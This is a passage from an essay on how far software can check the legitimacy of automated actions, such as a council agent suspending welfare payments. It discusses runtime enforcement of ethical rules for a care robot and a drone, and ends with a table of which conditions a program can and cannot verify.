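| The register lists a newer policy than the agent has | Cannot determine | The policy version |

The rebuilt agent would have refused to act on 3 June because children were involved, no officer had consented and one record was six weeks old. A new record might have settled whether there was a conflict, but the agent would still have lacked an officer's consent. The tenant's ineligibility wouldn't have changed the result either.

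Even with the same three possible results, the original agent would have returned "permit" under January's rules. The check against the register could have stopped the suspension even if nobody had yet turned the March policy into code, as long as the policy was in the register.

The council also has to decide what happens while a case is unresolved. If the case is about suspending a payment, the payment should continue while an officer looks into it. But if a family is applying for its first payment, changing nothing leaves them without money. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) describes biometric welfare systems in which failed identity checks have kept people from benefits they were legally entitled to. "Do nothing when in doubt" is therefore a poor general rule. The council could instead make a provisional payment to the new applicant while an officer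 checks the file.

### Rules about ethics and social norms

Those conditions are mostly facts that an office already records. Some engineers also want software to apply social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. These set out what a system should do in a given situation, followed by exceptions introduced by "unless".

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine such rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes through a rehabilitation programme. A separate program, the enforcer, uses information from the robot to work out which rule applies and what the robot must do. One rule covers a patient who isn't exercising. After a minute's rest, the robot shows the next exercise, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them to finish. If it has already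 encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The team tested the enforcer in 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions. It chose the expected response every time and took 76.1 milliseconds on average. Larger sets of rules took longer, but the part of the program that applies them needed only about 15 milliseconds for 40 rules. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot.

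The expected responses came from the same nine rules, so the perfect score shows that the enforcer follows its rules, not that the rules are good. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the robot considers physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. If someone stops early because their knee hurts, the robot will first tell them to carry on, and a test would count that response as correct. The team chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and would deal with severe problems outside these rules.

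### What passing a check doesn't show

A rule can also fail to capture the idea behind it. The same team's *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a firefighting drone as its example. When its camera starts, the drone sounds an alarm, unless someone is nearby, in which case it flies home to spare them the noise. The rule requires neither response above 35°C, a temperature meant to indicate fire. On a 36°C summer day with no fire, the drone could therefore sound an alarm next to a bystander without breaking the rule.

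Public officials work with even vaguer standards, such as "reasonable suspicion". Niazi and colleagues warn that when a system replaces such a standard with a score and a threshold, these become the only reasons for its actions. A score of 0.83 is much harder to argue with than an officer's explanation of why someone's behaviour was suspicious, which a court can disagree with.

The evidence a check relies on may also be false. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop but has only 0.8 metres of reliably clear space ahead. A good check would stop it. But if an old map shows three clear metres, the robot passes the check and drives on, with no error message. More checks wouldn't help if they all relied on that map.

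A check also doesn't establish that whoever wrote the rules was entitled to set them. To validate the care robot's rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. One thought a restriction on sharing patients' data was a legal requirement, while two others thought it protected patients' autonomy. The team chose the legal interpretation, which affected only the rule's label, but elsewhere a similar choice could determine what the robot does to a patient. The paper on the drone envisages a wider group of ethicists, lawyers and other experts, as well as consultation with stakeholders. That should produce better rules, but expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to impose them.

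Engineers can reply that they never claimed otherwise. Lavi leaves the choice of conditions to others, and Bhadane and colleagues say their controller can't enforce a rule nobody has encoded or tell whether a well-supported assessment is right. Human officials also apply rules they didn't write, using files they can't fully verify. Writing a rule precisely also makes it easier to criticize. Anyone who reads the care robot's rule can see the problem with the sore knee, whereas a nurse's habit of urging patients on might go unnoticed for years.

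This reply is persuasive about vague rules and false evidence, because people can correct both once they notice the problem. It also seems right that many failures are ordinary ones a check would catch, including the missing consent on 3 June. But it doesn't answer the objection about entitlement. Requiring the council's digital signature on every rule would stop a contractor from quietly adding one, but it wouldn't show that the council had the right to make the rule. The word "legitimacy" is therefore risky in a program's output, because a manager who reads "legitimacy: allowed" may think the software has settled that question.

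### Which conditions software can check

Just before it acts, a program can check some of the proposed grounds and safeguards for legitimate action much more fully than others.

| Condition | Can software check it? | What it can or can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The approval is still in force | Yes | Its expiry date and any withdrawal that someone has entered |
| Each link in the delegation had the power it passed on | Yes, after the first link | The recorded powers of each link |
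| The affected person received notice in time | Mostly | When the council sent it, but perhaps not whether they read it |
| The system is within its approved conditions | In part | Whether its readings fit its written limits, either of which may be wrong |
| The principal would still want the action | In part | Known changes of mind, but not ones nobody has entered |
| The affected person consented | In part | That they clicked "agree", but not that they understood or had a real choice |
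| The system decides better than a person would | In part | Its past accuracy, but not whether this case resembles the past ones |
| An officer considered the case | In part | That they opened the file and approved the action, but not that they thought about it |
| The person can challenge the action | In part | That there is an appeal route, but not that the reviewer will listen |
| Somebody will answer for the action | In part | That the file names someone, but not that anyone will question them |
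| The principal has a right to do this to the affected person | No | This is a moral and legal judgement about the two of them |
| Reasonable people could accept the rule | No | A program can store arguments for the rule, but not settle whether they succeed |
| Voters had a fair say in the rule | No | A record of the vote doesn't show whose views counted |

Even a "yes" in the table depends on people entering the right facts. The table omits public acceptance because a favourable result in a council survey wouldn't by itself make a suspension legitimate.

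For the last three conditions, the council can make the agent's permission to act depend on a decision by people. Suppose the councillors have to vote every January on whether the agent may keep suspending payments, and it stops doing so on 1 February unless the register shows a vote in favour. The agent can check the date and the result. A tenant who thinks the councillors ignored people like them will have to raise that with the councillors.
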